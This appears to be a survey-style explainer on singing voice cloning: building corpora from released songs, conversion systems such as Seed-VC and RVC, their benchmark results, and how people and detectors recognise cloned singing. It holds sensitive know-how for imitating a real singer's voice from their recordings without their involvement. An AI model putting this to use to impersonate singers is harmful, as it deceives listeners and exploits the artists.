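One solution is to keep only songs that come with lyrics for each sentence, as the pipeline in *VocalParse* (2026) does because it needs them to cut up the audio. Speech recognition can replace missing lyrics, as in VocalRender's pipeline, but recognisers trained only on speech can fail badly on singing. Gu and colleagues found that one such model got about 61% of words wrong. Further training on ten hours of labelled singing reduced its error rate to 7.8%. Whisper, a general recogniser from OpenAI, had an error rate of 8.8% without such training.

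### DeepSinger

*DeepSinger* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2020) was the first singing synthesizer built from songs mined directly from the web. It used no studio recordings of singing and no manual labelling. The team downloaded tens of thousands of songs by hundreds of singers, with lyrics, from a music website. The songs were in Mandarin, Cantonese and English. They removed songs shorter than one minute or longer than five, concert recordings, and some songs by bands or several singers, then used Spleeter to extract the vocals.

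Ren and colleagues then trained a speech recogniser on the extracted vocals and the lyrics to find when each phoneme occurs. For each phoneme it outputs, the recogniser spreads a total weight of 1 over the frames of audio, and the frames with the most weight show roughly where the phoneme is. A whole song was too much to learn at once, so training began with the first 10% of each song and added 2% with every pass through the corpus. An extra term in the loss favoured weights near a diagonal, because the words and the audio run in the same order. The program then cut the songs into lines and continued training on those.

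The weights are blurry, so a second algorithm looks for sharp boundaries. Suppose the singer sings "sa" over four frames, and the recogniser gives these weights:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "s" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "a" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The algorithm scores each possible boundary by adding up the weights that fall on the correct side. If the "s" ends after frame 1, the score is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6. Ending it after frame 2 gives 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7, and ending it after frame 3 gives 1.4. The algorithm therefore gives each phoneme two frames. The score can also be used to filter out bad lines, because a poor recording or the wrong lyrics produce weights that fit no boundary well. Ren and colleagues discarded lines that scored below 0.6, presumably as an average per phoneme, which would be 0.85 in this example.

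The final dataset contains 2,973 songs by 89 singers, probably less than 15% of the songs downloaded. The table shows the data from each language, the alignment accuracy on 50 hand-marked sentences per language, and the ratings that at least 20 native speakers gave the singing on a scale of 1 to 5.

| | Mandarin | Cantonese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singers | 25 | 41 | 23 |
| Songs kept | 1,910 | 322 | 741 |
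| Hours of singing | 62.6 | 18.8 | 11.4 |
| Seconds per song | 118 | 211 | 56 |
| Singing assigned to the right line | 83.1% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| Average error of word or character boundaries | 76 ms | 85 ms | 93 ms |
| Rating of real singing | 4.36 | 4.38 | 4.15 |
| Rating of real singing after the vocoder | 4.12 | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Rating of DeepSinger | 3.78 | 3.42 | 3.52 |

Ren and colleagues consider the alignment highly accurate, and on Mandarin it matched a widely used tool for speech, whose average error was 78.5 ms. But most English phonemes in their corpus last between 10 and 100 ms, so a typical error of 93 ms can be as long as the phoneme. These errors probably contributed to the gap in the ratings. The vocoder, which calculated the waveform by fixed rules, lowered ratings by 0.2 to 0.24 points even with real singing.

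Ren and colleagues also tested how much a noisy recording harms the cloned voice. DeepSinger takes its timbre from a reference clip of the singer. Its Mandarin singing was rated 3.78 with a clean clip, 3.42 with a normal clip and 3.27 with a noisy clip of the same person. A version that learned one fixed embedding per singer scored 3.36, because the embedding averaged the noise of all the singer's recordings. In a direct comparison after training on noisy singing, 66.2% of choices favoured the version with the reference clip and 7% favoured the fixed embedding. After training on clean singing, the split was almost even, at 28.5% and 26.2%. One cleanly separated passage can therefore make up for a good deal of noise in the rest of the corpus.

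The likeness was moderate. On a scale from 1 to 5, listeners rated the synthetic voice's similarity to the reference at 3.68 in Mandarin and 3.39 in English. Two real recordings of the same singer scored 4.65 and 4.53, and recordings of different singers scored 1.32 and 1.48. DeepSinger also took its pitch and timing from a demonstration recording, so a human still supplied the performance. Ren and colleagues acknowledged that its singing was easy to recognise as synthetic because it lacked breaths and varied expression, and said they did not aim to clone human singers.

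### How much of a song is left

DeepSinger got 56 seconds of usable singing per English song, about a quarter of a three-and-a-half-minute song. Part of every song has no singing, and the filter probably also rejected more lines in English, where the aligner was least accurate. The English songs it kept have about 18 usable lines each, compared with 27 in Mandarin and 46 in Cantonese.

Later work has overcome several of DeepSinger's limits. Spleeter could not separate the lead from the backing vocals or remove reverberation, but both are now routine steps in building a corpus. Neural vocoders have replaced the fixed rules. SoulX-Singer's corpus is about 450 times as large as DeepSinger's, and the system does not need a demonstration recording. SoulX-Singer still depends on published lyrics, and the engineer's equalization and compression remain in the voice.

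A shortage of recordings matters less for a new singer than it did in 2020, because models now do most of their learning from other people's voices. At DeepSinger's English yield, four songs provide about three minutes and 40 seconds of singing, slightly more than the natural singing Blaauw and colleagues used to clone an English-singing man in 2019. Their recordings were cleaner than separated vocals, so a singer's catalogue would need to supply somewhat more. Conversion also avoids the lyrics filter that removed many of DeepSinger's lines.

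## Singing voice conversion

Conversion doesn't need a score or lyrics, so it is the usual way to clone a singer from released songs. The software takes someone's performance of the song and extracts the words and their phonetic detail, which researchers call the content, along with F0 and sometimes loudness. It discards the performer's timbre, adds a description of the target's, and generates sound from the combination. Huang, Violeta and colleagues (2023) report in *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* that most teams in that year's contest built their systems this way.

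Some early systems needed both singers to record the same songs, so that a statistical model could learn which spectrum of one voice corresponded to which spectrum of the other. Current systems can learn from almost any singing. They extract the content and F0 of a recording, add a description of the same singer's timbre, and train a network to rebuild the recording from these parts, using the original as the correct answer. During conversion, the content and F0 come from the performer and the timbre comes from the target singer.

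Chen and colleagues released YingMusic-SVC, a singing voice conversion system, in December 2025. It extends Seed-VC, an open-source converter described in *Zero-shot Voice Conversion with Diffusion Transformers* (Liu, 2024).

### What the system takes from the performance

A content encoder is a network that turns each short stretch of singing into a list of numbers describing the speech sound. One kind comes from speech recognisers and outputs the probability of every phoneme at each moment, perhaps 85% "ah" and 10% "aw". Other encoders, such as HuBERT and WavLM, learn from unlabelled speech by predicting hidden passages. In the 2023 contest, 12 teams used encoders like HuBERT and seven used a recogniser's probabilities. Neither kind has to transcribe the words. Both can pass on how the performer pronounced a vowel as well as which vowel it was, so some of the performer's accent probably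 survives the conversion.

Seed-VC rounds F0, which carries the melody, to one of 256 steps on a logarithmic scale. If those steps evenly covered a singing range of 60 to 1,500 Hz, each would be about 22 cents wide, fine enough to keep the outline of the performer's vibrato.

The performer and the target may have different ranges. In *Neural Concatenative Singing Voice Conversion*, Sha, Li and colleagues (2023) multiply the performer's F0 by the ratio of the two singers' median pitches. If a man's median is 200 Hz and the target's is 300 Hz, every note rises by a factor of 1.5, or about seven semitones, and the vocal no longer fits the original backing track. When one singer is male and the other female, Chen and colleagues instead shift the pitch by an octave, which keeps the song in the same key.

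Sha and colleagues also copy the performer's loudness. YingMusic-SVC has no separate input for it, so loudness presumably reaches the generator through the content features.

### Keeping the performer's timbre out

Content features usually retain traces of the performer's timbre. In training, the performer and the target are the same person, so the network learns to rely on those traces. In a real conversion, the traces come from a different singer, and the result sounds like a mixture of the two. Researchers call this timbre leakage. Compressing the content features into fewer numbers or a small set of codes reduces the leakage, but Liu notes that it also removes phonetic detail, so listeners understand fewer words.

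Seed-VC addresses the problem during training with a timbre shifter, a second conversion program. The shifter makes a recording by singer A sound like another singer, B, and the content encoder processes this altered version. The network must still rebuild A's original recording. Any timbre left in the content is now B's and doesn't help with this, so the network learns to take the timbre from the description of A. The shifter's output doesn't need to be good, as long as it sounds different from A. This also makes training closer to real use, where content and timbre come from different people.

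Chen and colleagues replaced Liu's shifter with an RVC model trained on 120 singers, and the program picks one of them at random each time. Without the new shifter, a speech recogniser got 9.7% of characters wrong on clean vocals, up from 9.2%, and a computed similarity score fell from 0.802 to 0.798. In *Poly-SVC*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the shifter from their own system, and listeners' ratings of likeness fell from 3.78 to 3.66 out of 5, a drop about the size of the margin of error. Shifting the timbre probably helps, but these tests show only a small effect.

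### An embedding that follows the melody

A single fixed embedding cannot follow the changes in a singer's timbre from low notes to high ones, so YingMusic-SVC adjusts it at every moment according to the pitch:

h(t) = e + α · Δe(t), where Δe(t) = MLP([f(t); e])

Here e is the target's fixed embedding, f(t) is a list of numbers representing the performer's F0 at time t, and MLP is a small neural network that takes e and f(t) joined together and outputs Δe(t), a correction to the embedding. The factor α, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5, limits the correction's strength. For example, if an embedding had only two numbers, 0.60 and −0.20, and the correction for a high note were 0.10 and 0.40, the embedding for that note would become 0.65 and 0.00.

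The idea is sensible, but the measured gain is tiny. Removing the adjustment lowered the aesthetic rating that a program predicted for clean vocals from 5.79 to 5.75. On vocals extracted from a full mix, removing it reduced the share of wrong characters from 18.7% to 18.1%. The network also has no information about how the target sings high notes unless the reference includes some, so it can only reproduce what singers with similar embeddings do at that pitch.

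### From noise to a new voice

The generator uses flow matching, like SoulX-Singer, but the performance takes the place of the score. Chen and colleagues number the path from pure singing at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1:

x(t) = (1 − t) · m + t · ε

Here m is the real spectrogram and ε is the noise. The network learns to predict u = ε − m from the mixture, t, the content, F0 and the adjusted embedding. If one point of the spectrogram has the value 2 and the noise there is −1, then halfway along the path the mixture is 0.5 and u is −3. With perfect predictions and ten equal steps back from t = 1 to t = 0, the value at that point would rise from −1 to 2, by 0.3 at each step.

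High frequencies contain little energy in singing, so a network trained on the plain squared difference between u and its prediction can neglect them, although they carry breath and the sharpness of consonants. Chen and colleagues therefore weight the spectrogram's 128 frequency bands differently:

loss = Σ_c w_c(t) · (u_c − v_c)²

w_c(t) = (1/σ_c) · (1 + 0.4 · s(t) · g(c))

The network's prediction for band c is v_c, and σ_c measures how much u varies in that band. The factor g(c) rises from 0 for the lowest bands to 1 for the highest 30%, and s(t) = 3(1 − t)² grows as the noise disappears. The top bands get no extra weight at the noisy end of the path, but their weight is 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 times as large at the clean end, because fine detail takes shape there. Removing the weighting raised the character error rate on clean vocals from 9.2% to 9.4% but slightly improved the aesthetic score.

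Besides the embedding, the network receives a clip of the target's voice. In training, the program leaves the opening of each recording clean and turns the rest into noise, and the network learns to reconstruct the noisy part with the clean opening as a reference. In conversion, the target clip serves as the opening. Liu introduced this arrangement because a single embedding cannot hold all the nuances of a voice the network has never encountered.

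YingMusic-SVC's training data consisted of 2,000 hours of speech, about 230 hours of singing from public corpora, and 500 hours from professional multitrack recordings. None of it has to come from the person whose voice the system imitates.

### Training on one singer, or using one clip

So-VITS-SVC and RVC, two popular open-source programs, need further training on recordings of the target singer, so each voice has its own model. So-VITS-SVC takes its content features from HuBERT and generates sound with a network design borrowed from speech synthesis. In June 2023 the project had more than 15,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and five teams in that year's contest said they had built directly on it. Huang and colleagues gave the teams about 12 minutes of singing from each target singer, taken from six songs. Teams often trained a model on many voices and then fine-tuned it on these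 recordings.

Retrieval-based voice conversion (RVC) adds a lookup of content features stored from the target's training recordings. It finds the ones nearest to the performer's features and feeds them to the generator. The performer's "ah" then reaches the generator partly as the target's own "ah", which brings the timbre closer to the target's.

*Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (2023) takes this idea further for speech by replacing every content feature with the average of its nearest neighbours in the target's recordings. The method has no explicit control of pitch, so it produces off-key singing. Sha and colleagues solved this by supplying the pitch (F0) separately. Their system, NeuCoSVC, represents every 20 milliseconds of the target's singing as a list of 1,024 numbers. It does the same for the performance, then replaces each of the performance's lists with the average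 of the four most similar lists from the target.

This method resembles a fragment library more than any other conversion method does. Ten minutes of reference singing provide a pool of 30,000 frames, and the singing does not have to be scripted, because the system matches single sounds instead of transitions between sounds. A five-second clip contained 14 different phonemes, 30 seconds contained 38, a minute 46, and 90 seconds 49. A diphone library built from found songs would need more than a hundred songs to cover its rarer pairs. Listeners found the converted singing intelligible and natural with one minute of reference audio, and more audio added little. The generator also smooths the joins, which were a problem in earlier attempts to assemble conversions from pieces of sound.

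Eighteen listeners rated NeuCoSVC 3.95 for naturalness and 3.59 for likeness when it had about ten minutes of reference singing. A comparison system that stored the target voice as a single embedding got 3.42 and 3.38. NeuCoSVC's ratings dropped to 3.56 and 3.48 when the reference was half a minute of speech instead of singing.

Zero-shot systems need one short recording of the target voice and no training on it. *DurIAN-SC* (2020) converted singing using only 20 seconds of the target's ordinary speech. Liu reports that in speech conversion, Seed-VC matched the target speaker's voice at least as closely as models trained on that speaker, with far fewer wrong words.

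Two recent comparisons suggest that zero-shot systems perform nearly as well as models trained on the target singer, or better. In a listening test by Geng and colleagues, the zero-shot system Seed-VC scored 3.74 for likeness on clean vocals, compared with 3.15 for So-VITS-SVC, which is trained on the target singer. In *Towards Unified Song Generation and Singing Voice Conversion with Accompaniment Co-Generation*, Zhang, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found practically no difference between So-VITS-SVC (3.73) and HQ-SVC (3.68), a zero-shot system for cases with little data. Neither paper reports how much of the target's singing was used to train its So-VITS-SVC model, so a carefully prepared model of one singer could still do better.

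### Tests on real songs

Researchers usually test conversion on clean solo singing, but a vocal taken from a finished song is seldom both clean and solo. Chen and colleagues compared clean, mixed and extracted lead vocals to test their separator, and also ran two other converters, FreeSVC and Seed-VC, on the same clips. The clips lasted 10 to 20 seconds, and the test used five target voices.

Geng and colleagues used 20 clips and two target voices. Ten clips had a single melody, and some were speech. The other ten were vocals with harmonies, in Chinese, English, Cantonese and Japanese. The 12 listeners knew basic music theory. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. They can be compared only within one test.

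| Test | System | Naturalness, clean | Likeness, clean | Naturalness, with harmonies | Likeness, with harmonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | FreeSVC | 2.47 | 1.83 | 2.02 | 1.91 |
| | Seed-VC | 3.98 | 3.09 | 2.93 | 2.78 |
| | YingMusic-SVC | 4.26 | 3.08 | 3.31 | 3.12 |
| Geng and colleagues | So-VITS-SVC | 3.57 | 3.15 | 1.64 | 2.08 |
| | DDSP-SVC | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
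| | Seed-VC | 3.85 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.40 |
| | Poly-SVC | 3.98 | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| | Unconverted recording | 4.12 | – | 3.92 | – |

Harmonies lowered Seed-VC's naturalness score by about a point in one test and half a point in the other, and So-VITS-SVC's by almost two. The main cause is the pitch tracker, which can mistake a backing singer's note for the lead's. In Chen and colleagues' test, the correlation between the pitch of the original and Seed-VC's output was 98% on clean vocals, 89% on vocals from the separator and 84% on mixed vocals. Listeners rated Seed-VC's conversions of the separated vocals 3.46, about half a point below YingMusic-SVC's.

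Chen and colleagues prepared their system for such material by training it to produce a clean lead vocal from corrupted input. They randomly made the F0 curve shake, slide or jump, and mixed in backing vocals. This stage raised naturalness from 2.85 to 3.23 on mixed vocals and from 3.51 to 3.86 on extracted ones, far more than the singing-specific parts of the design seem to have contributed. A final stage used reinforcement learning, with rewards based on automatic scores for aesthetics, intelligibility and likeness. Naturalness then rose by less than 0.1 on the difficult vocals and fell by 0.11 on clean ones, but with only ten listeners, changes that small are weak evidence of a real difference.

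Zheng and colleagues, from the same company, had earlier used the same approach in R2-SVC, with echo and reverberation among the simulated faults. They tested it with ten target voices, on ordinary clips and on a "hard" set that imitates industrial production. Listeners rated it almost the same as Seed-VC on the ordinary clips. On the hard set, R2-SVC scored 2.64 against 1.21 for Seed-VC on one of the two listener ratings, and 2.90 against 2.79 on the other. The large gain is in likeness according to the paper's table, but in naturalness according to its text, with likeness similar, so the labels may be swapped. The paper doesn't state how many people listened. Both systems lost many words on the hard set, where the recogniser got about 26% of characters wrong, roughly twice as many as on ordinary clips.

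Poly-SVC keeps the harmonies in a vocal instead of reducing it to one pitch, and presumably converts them to the target's voice too. This works for a full-sounding chorus, but not when a producer needs the lead alone. The system replaces the F0 curve with a spectrogram that can show several notes at once, with rows a semitone apart and a range cropped to 32 Hz–1 kHz. It learns to ignore timbre in the spectrogram by training on a small set of recordings with known notes. On harmonies, it came within 0.17 points of the unconverted recordings in naturalness, but on single melodies its lead over Seed-VC was within the margin of error.

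These results are weaker on likeness to the target singer. YingMusic-SVC's likeness rating stayed at about 3.1 out of 5 on every kind of vocal, whereas two real recordings of the same singer scored above 4.5 on a similar scale in the DeepSinger test. Computed similarity scores can also be misleading. On the hard set, R2-SVC scored 81% without its singing-trained timbre extractor and 76% with it, but listeners rated the version without it lower on both questions.

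### Two conversion contests

In the 2023 Singing Voice Conversion Challenge, 24 teams converted recordings into the voices of four target singers. They received singing recordings for two of the targets, but only four to seven minutes of speech for the other two. The best systems were statistically indistinguishable from real singing in naturalness. No team matched the real singers in likeness, although several systems had done so for speech in a similar contest in 2020. Training on speech gave worse results, with only eight teams scoring above 3.0 for naturalness, compared with fourteen when they trained on singing.

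Likeness was hard for listeners to judge, even between real recordings. Two real recordings of the same person received an average likeness score of 3.4 out of 4 for the targets with sung data and 3.0 for those with spoken data. Huang and colleagues checked the recordings and found that different phrases by one singer, even in the same song, can sound like different people.

More than 60 teams registered for the 2025 contest, which was on changing a singer's style, but only seven submitted systems. Violeta and colleagues attribute the low number to the novelty of the task and to teams' dissatisfaction with their own results. The best systems scored about 3.7 for naturalness, against 3.9 for real recordings. The organisers attribute the strong identity scores partly to listeners hearing three clips of the real singer instead of one as before.

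Style is difficult to convert because ordinary conversion copies the performer's F0 closely, so a straight note stays straight. A system that changes style must replace the fine movement of the pitch while keeping the tune. Serenade, one of the organisers' baseline systems, imitated styles well but lost the original melody and sounded unnatural. A version that restored the performer's F0 kept the tune but lost much of the style.

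*S2Voice*, the winning entry by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), has two stages. In the first, the system represents the melody by the strength of each of the twelve notes of the octave, which leaves out details such as vibrato. A network similar to a language model then generates codes for the words, the tune and a new singing style, guided by a clip in that style. In the second stage, a flow-matching network turns the codes into a spectrogram with the right timbre.

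A timbre clip also contains style, which can leak into the result just as timbre leaks through content features. Wang and colleagues therefore added an embedding from a speaker-recognition network that responds mostly to identity, and correct identifications of the singer rose from 56% to 59%. When the singer was new to the system, listeners recognised the intended style 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the baseline and 78% for real recordings. The organisers' paper reports about 90% for real recordings, so the system trails them by between 8 and about 20 points.

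Another weakness of these percentages is that a converted clip could do well just by being far from the original, because listeners only decided whether it was closer to the original style or the target style. When the organisers instead asked which of two systems came closer to the target, the style ranking changed completely. The new ranking also correlated more strongly with the naturalness ratings (about 0.5 instead of 0.2), so listeners may have partly chosen the clip that sounded better.

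Progress since then has been uneven. *Vibrato Expression Control for Singing Voice Conversion with Improving Independent Control* (2026) reports that Vevo1.5, one of the stronger existing systems, turned straight notes into recognisable vibrato with an accuracy of only 0.488. The paper's own system changed styles best, but NeuCoSVC2 and a singing version of Seed-VC sounded more natural and more like the singer.

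*ProSing* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose a singing technique and the exact passage to apply it to. The model was trained on pairs of recordings in which the same person sings a phrase with and without the technique. It isolates vibrato much as Sinsy does, but keeps only oscillations between 3 and 9 cycles per second. In a test with 28 listeners, passages with several techniques scored 2.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 1.41 for TCSinger. However, stronger technique preserved less of the singer's identity. Training on the pairs cut a computed similarity score from 0.75 to 0.54, and adding recordings of other singers raised it only to 0.63.

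All of this work concerns named techniques. A convincing clone of a well-known singer would also have to use those techniques where the singer would, and neither contest tested that.

### Songs composed in a cloned voice

Song generators produce the melody, singing and accompaniment together from lyrics and a written description such as "slow piano ballad". The description can specify a young female voice, but many generators offer no way to choose a particular person's voice. Others, including YuE and DiffRhythm+, can also imitate a voice from a recording.

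UniSinger, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, combines song generation with voice conversion in one network. They collected 30,000 hours of existing songs, separated the vocals, and used 20,000 hours for training. They trained the network in four stages, first to generate songs from text, then to convert voices, then to generate songs from text and a singer embedding, and finally to convert a vocal while generating a new accompaniment for it. At each stage, they masked the inputs that the task did not need. During the voice conversion stage, the network received only content features and the singer embedding, so it had to take the timbre from the embedding. It could then use the same embedding when generating songs.

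Without the conversion stage, the computed similarity between UniSinger's singing and the target fell from 69% to 53%, which supports this account. That is about the same as for SongLM (55%) and ACE-Step (52%), two generators without voice cloning. The complete system had the highest computed similarity, ahead of YuE at 65%, but the 30 listeners gave YuE the highest typical rating for likeness. YuE is about twice the size of UniSinger and was trained on 650,000 hours of audio, so scale seems to have compensated for its lack of a special conversion stage. Both systems still had trouble with words, and a recogniser got about 20% of UniSinger's phonemes and 22% of YuE's wrong.

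When UniSinger converted an existing vocal and composed a new backing for it, listeners rated the fit between voice and accompaniment 3.89 out of 5. HQ-SVC and So-VITS-SVC, paired with a separate program for the backing, scored 3.41 and 3.52. But UniSinger's converted voice followed the original melody less closely, and resembled the target singer slightly less, than when it converted the voice alone.

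A song that UniSinger composes from text has no performer, and its phrasing comes from patterns in thousands of hours of other people's singing.

### Conversion and sample-based synthesis compared

The table describes the usual case for each method, but there are exceptions. Yamaha built hide's voice from old recordings, for example, and a singer can record new material for a conversion model.

| | Sample-based synthesis | Singing voice conversion |
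|---|---|---|
| Source material | A script covering the sound pairs of a language, sung plainly at several fixed pitches over three to six hours | Any singing by the target, often extracted from released songs: about 12 minutes for each fine-tuned model in the 2023 contest, or one short clip for a zero-shot system |
| What the system stores | Several thousand labelled fragments of the singer's voice | Weights fine-tuned on the singer, an embedding, or the clip itself; RVC and NeuCoSVC also keep a pool of the singer's content features |
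| Who supplies the expression | The user, by drawing curves and choosing recorded templates, or a guide singer through a program such as VocaListener | The person who performs the song; systems that convert style generate part of it |
| The singer's part in the making | Records the script, so has to cooperate | None required, and may not know |
| Typical faults | Audible joins, uneven timbre, artefacts from large changes of pitch, stiff phrasing unless the user works on it | Traces of the performer's timbre, jumps in pitch where harmonies remain, blurred words, and the performer's mannerisms in the target's voice |

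## Recognising cloned singing

Blurred words, jumps in pitch and traces of the source performer could all reveal that a voice has been converted. Few researchers have tested how often people notice such faults in a clone of a singer they know, so much of the evidence comes from cloned speech and from AI singing that doesn't imitate a particular person.

### What listeners notice

The study closest to this question is a bachelor's thesis, *Deepfake Audio Detection on YouTube* (Van Horen, 2024). In it, 68 people heard six real and six fake clips of famous singers, including Beyoncé and Taylor Swift, each lasting 8 to 15 seconds. They rated their agreement with the statement "this audio is real" from 1 to 7. The real clips averaged 4.72 and the fakes 4.17 (3.83 on the reversed scale in the thesis). Since 4 is neutral, listeners leaned slightly towards believing the fakes.

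Participants who recognised more of the voices were better at rejecting the fakes, with a correlation of 0.39, but no better at accepting the real clips. This makes sense, because someone who knows a voice can compare the copy with it. But younger participants also did better on the fakes and may know more pop singers, so age could explain part of the effect. Van Horen had told participants that the survey was about audio quality, and almost a third said afterwards that they would have listened more carefully if they had known its purpose. Most participants knew nearly all the singers, so the thesis is weak evidence about unfamiliar voices.

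Studies of cloned speech are larger than those of cloned singing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a clone for the real speaker in roughly four cases out of five. In this identity test, according to the 2024 preprint, each participant heard 44 pairs of clips and judged whether both came from one person, without knowing that some voices were artificial. When listeners heard one voice at a time and had to say whether it was real, they recognised only about 60% of the artificial ones. In *VIPBench* (2026), a speech benchmark with 1,290 listeners, the average judgement for a clone and its source was lower, at 0.59, where 1 would mean that everybody heard the same person. For the clone of a different speaker it was 0.27.

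The listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* did not know the voices they heard, and the paper raises the possibility that people who know the speaker well would find the same clones less convincing. Van Horen's correlation also suggests this. Fans may therefore be the people best able to detect a cloned singer, but nobody seems to have tested this properly.

People do little better than chance at recognising AI singing in general. Lancaster University's *Music editions* describes an online quiz in which people judge whether the singing voice in each of nine clips is human or AI-generated. By July 2026, the 883 responses averaged 4.92 correct answers, or 54.6%. The standard deviation was 1.65, only slightly above the 1.5 expected from guessing, so few participants can have been able to tell the difference reliably. Anyone can take the quiz, so its participants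 may not resemble the general public.

TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports a survey by Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. The 9,000 participants heard two AI-generated rock clips and an excerpt from a 1970 album, and 97% could not tell the difference. A single mistake counted as failure, but coin tossing would give three right answers 12.5% of the time. The participants did worse, probably because they tended to assume the clips were human. Someone who called 80% of clips human, whatever they were, would get all three right about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

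*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) reports that listeners could pick out the AI song from a pair when the two songs were very similar, but not when the pair was random. Backing music presumably makes a clone harder to spot by covering small faults, though none of these studies played the same cloned vocal both alone and in a mix.

Some of the faults are measurable. In a master's thesis, Xu (2025) compared original, cover and cloned versions of songs. The clones always had less jitter and shimmer, the small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. Xu suggests that cloning smooths these out too much, which makes the singing seem emotionless.

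### How a detector works

An automatic detector usually examines a clip of about four seconds. It first converts the sound into features, which can be a spectrogram but more often come from an encoder trained on unlabelled speech, like the content encoders in voice conversion. A popular encoder, XLS-R, was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. A classifier, a smaller network trained on labelled examples of real and fake singing, then turns the features into a score. A higher score means the clip is more likely to be real, and the detector flags every clip that scores below a threshold set by the operator.

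Suppose a detector gives five real clips scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clones scores of 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flags one real clip in five and misses one clone in five. With a threshold of 0.25, it flags no real clips but misses two clones. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the detector makes both mistakes equally often. Here it is 20%, compared with 50% for guessing.

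The EER is convenient for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. But researchers can only calculate it once they know which clips are real. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, and the two error rates may then differ widely on unfamiliar material.

### New singers and new languages

For *SingFake*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected about 29 hours each of real and fake singing, covering 40 singers, from websites where users upload content. Most of the fakes were made with versions of So-VITS-SVC. The team first tested detectors trained on speech, one of which had an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech but 38% on vocals separated from songs and 58% on full songs. Training on singing greatly reduced errors, but much less for Persian songs, which were absent from the training data.

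The Singing Voice Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2024 roughly doubled the number of songs in this collection. Nobody entered the part of the contest that used it, probably because of copyright concerns and lack of time, so Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2024) could report only their own baselines in *SVDD 2024*.

The most accurate detector on this material is Sing-HiResNet, which was trained on separated vocals and is described in *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Most speech encoders take 16,000 samples a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz, but Sing-HiResNet covers the range up to 22.05 kHz. It averages the scores of four networks. One examines the whole spectrogram, another only the band from 0 to 11 kHz, and a third only the band from 11 to 16.5 kHz. The fourth also examines the whole spectrogram,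 but it learned partly from the outputs of the two band networks. Adding the range above 16.5 kHz did not help, possibly because the faults there are too inconsistent.

The table gives EERs for the best SingFake detector, a challenge baseline that uses XLS-R, and Sing-HiResNet.

| Detector | Input | Singer in the training data | New singers | Persian songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingFake, 2023 | Full songs | 4.62% | 8.23% | 42.77% |
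| SingFake, 2023 | Separated vocals | 5.39% | 9.10% | 42.19% |
| Challenge baseline, 2024 | Full songs | – | 9.57% | 21.45% |
| Challenge baseline, 2024 | Separated vocals | – | 6.09% | 24.09% |
| Sing-HiResNet, 2026 | Separated vocals | – | 1.58% | 8.77% |

The "new singers" test changed between 2023 and 2024, so the first two rows in that column are only roughly comparable with the others. Much of the early progress on the Persian songs came from extra data. Another SingFake detector, which works on the raw waveform, went from 44% to 15% on separated vocals with almost the same design. Sing-HiResNet's figure is less certain because its Persian test had only 327 clips, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 13%. Chen and her colleagues also chose the combination of networks after comparing results on the test sets, which probably makes the score look slightly better than it should.

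Separating the vocals from a song before testing it removes the instruments, but it can also introduce artefacts or hide those left by cloning. In 2023, when four detectors were tested on singers new to them, three did better on separated vocals, while the best one did slightly better on full songs. The separator also tended to mistake string instruments for voices, which may have made detection less accurate on Persian music.

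The fakes in these collections are songs that uploaders labelled as fakes. Annotators checked those labels against titles, descriptions and what they knew of the singer, and a song in a language the artist never sings was an obvious clue. A clone that passed as a real record would be missing from the data or mislabelled as real. The error rates may therefore understate how hard the most deceptive clones are to recognise.

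### New cloning methods

The other part of the 2024 challenge used clean, unaccompanied vocals and attracted 47 teams. The training data contained fakes from eight systems, and the test contained fakes from six others. The winning team's EER was 1.65%, but the test was easier than six new systems would suggest. The ranking counted only five of them, and four of those were variants of So-VITS-SVC, as were two of the eight training systems. The winner's EER was between 0.06% and 0.37% on the four ranked variants and 4.19% on the fifth system, DiffSinger.

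The organisers left the sixth system, the commercial synthesizer ACE Studio, out of the ranking. The top eight teams all had error rates of about 50% on it. Two other teams had error rates of 84% and 93%, so their detectors could separate the real clips from the fakes but labelled them the wrong way round. The company behind ACE Studio supplied the real recordings for this comparison and may have processed them, so the recordings may have contributed as much to the failure as the synthesizer did.

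Hurt and Yang (2026), in *Which Layer to Trust*, compared the same ACE Studio clips with real singing from all the sources in the test, and their better detectors had EERs of roughly 12 to 14%. They put a small classifier on each layer of two large speech encoders, without training the encoders further. The middle layers worked best. Ten of the early and middle layers of XEUS, one of the encoders, had EERs of 1.2 to 1.7% on cloning methods from the training data, but 7.5 to 15.1% on the five ranked methods. Results on known methods also did not reliably predict which layer would do best on new ones.

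Sound quality also affected the error rate. The best layer's EER was 7.5% on clean clips and 7.6% after ordinary MP3 compression, but it rose to 15.7% with noise that had a hundredth of the singing's energy and to 19.5% with reverberation, which released vocals usually have. Hurt and Yang trained only on clean clips. Adding noise and reverberation to the training data would probably reduce these increases.

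### What 2% means at scale

Suppose a service receives 50,000 uploads, 1% of them clones, and its detector misclassifies 2% of clones and 2% of real songs. It catches 490 of the 500 clones but also wrongly flags 990 of the 49,500 real songs, so only about a third of its 1,480 flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of real and cloned songs, 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

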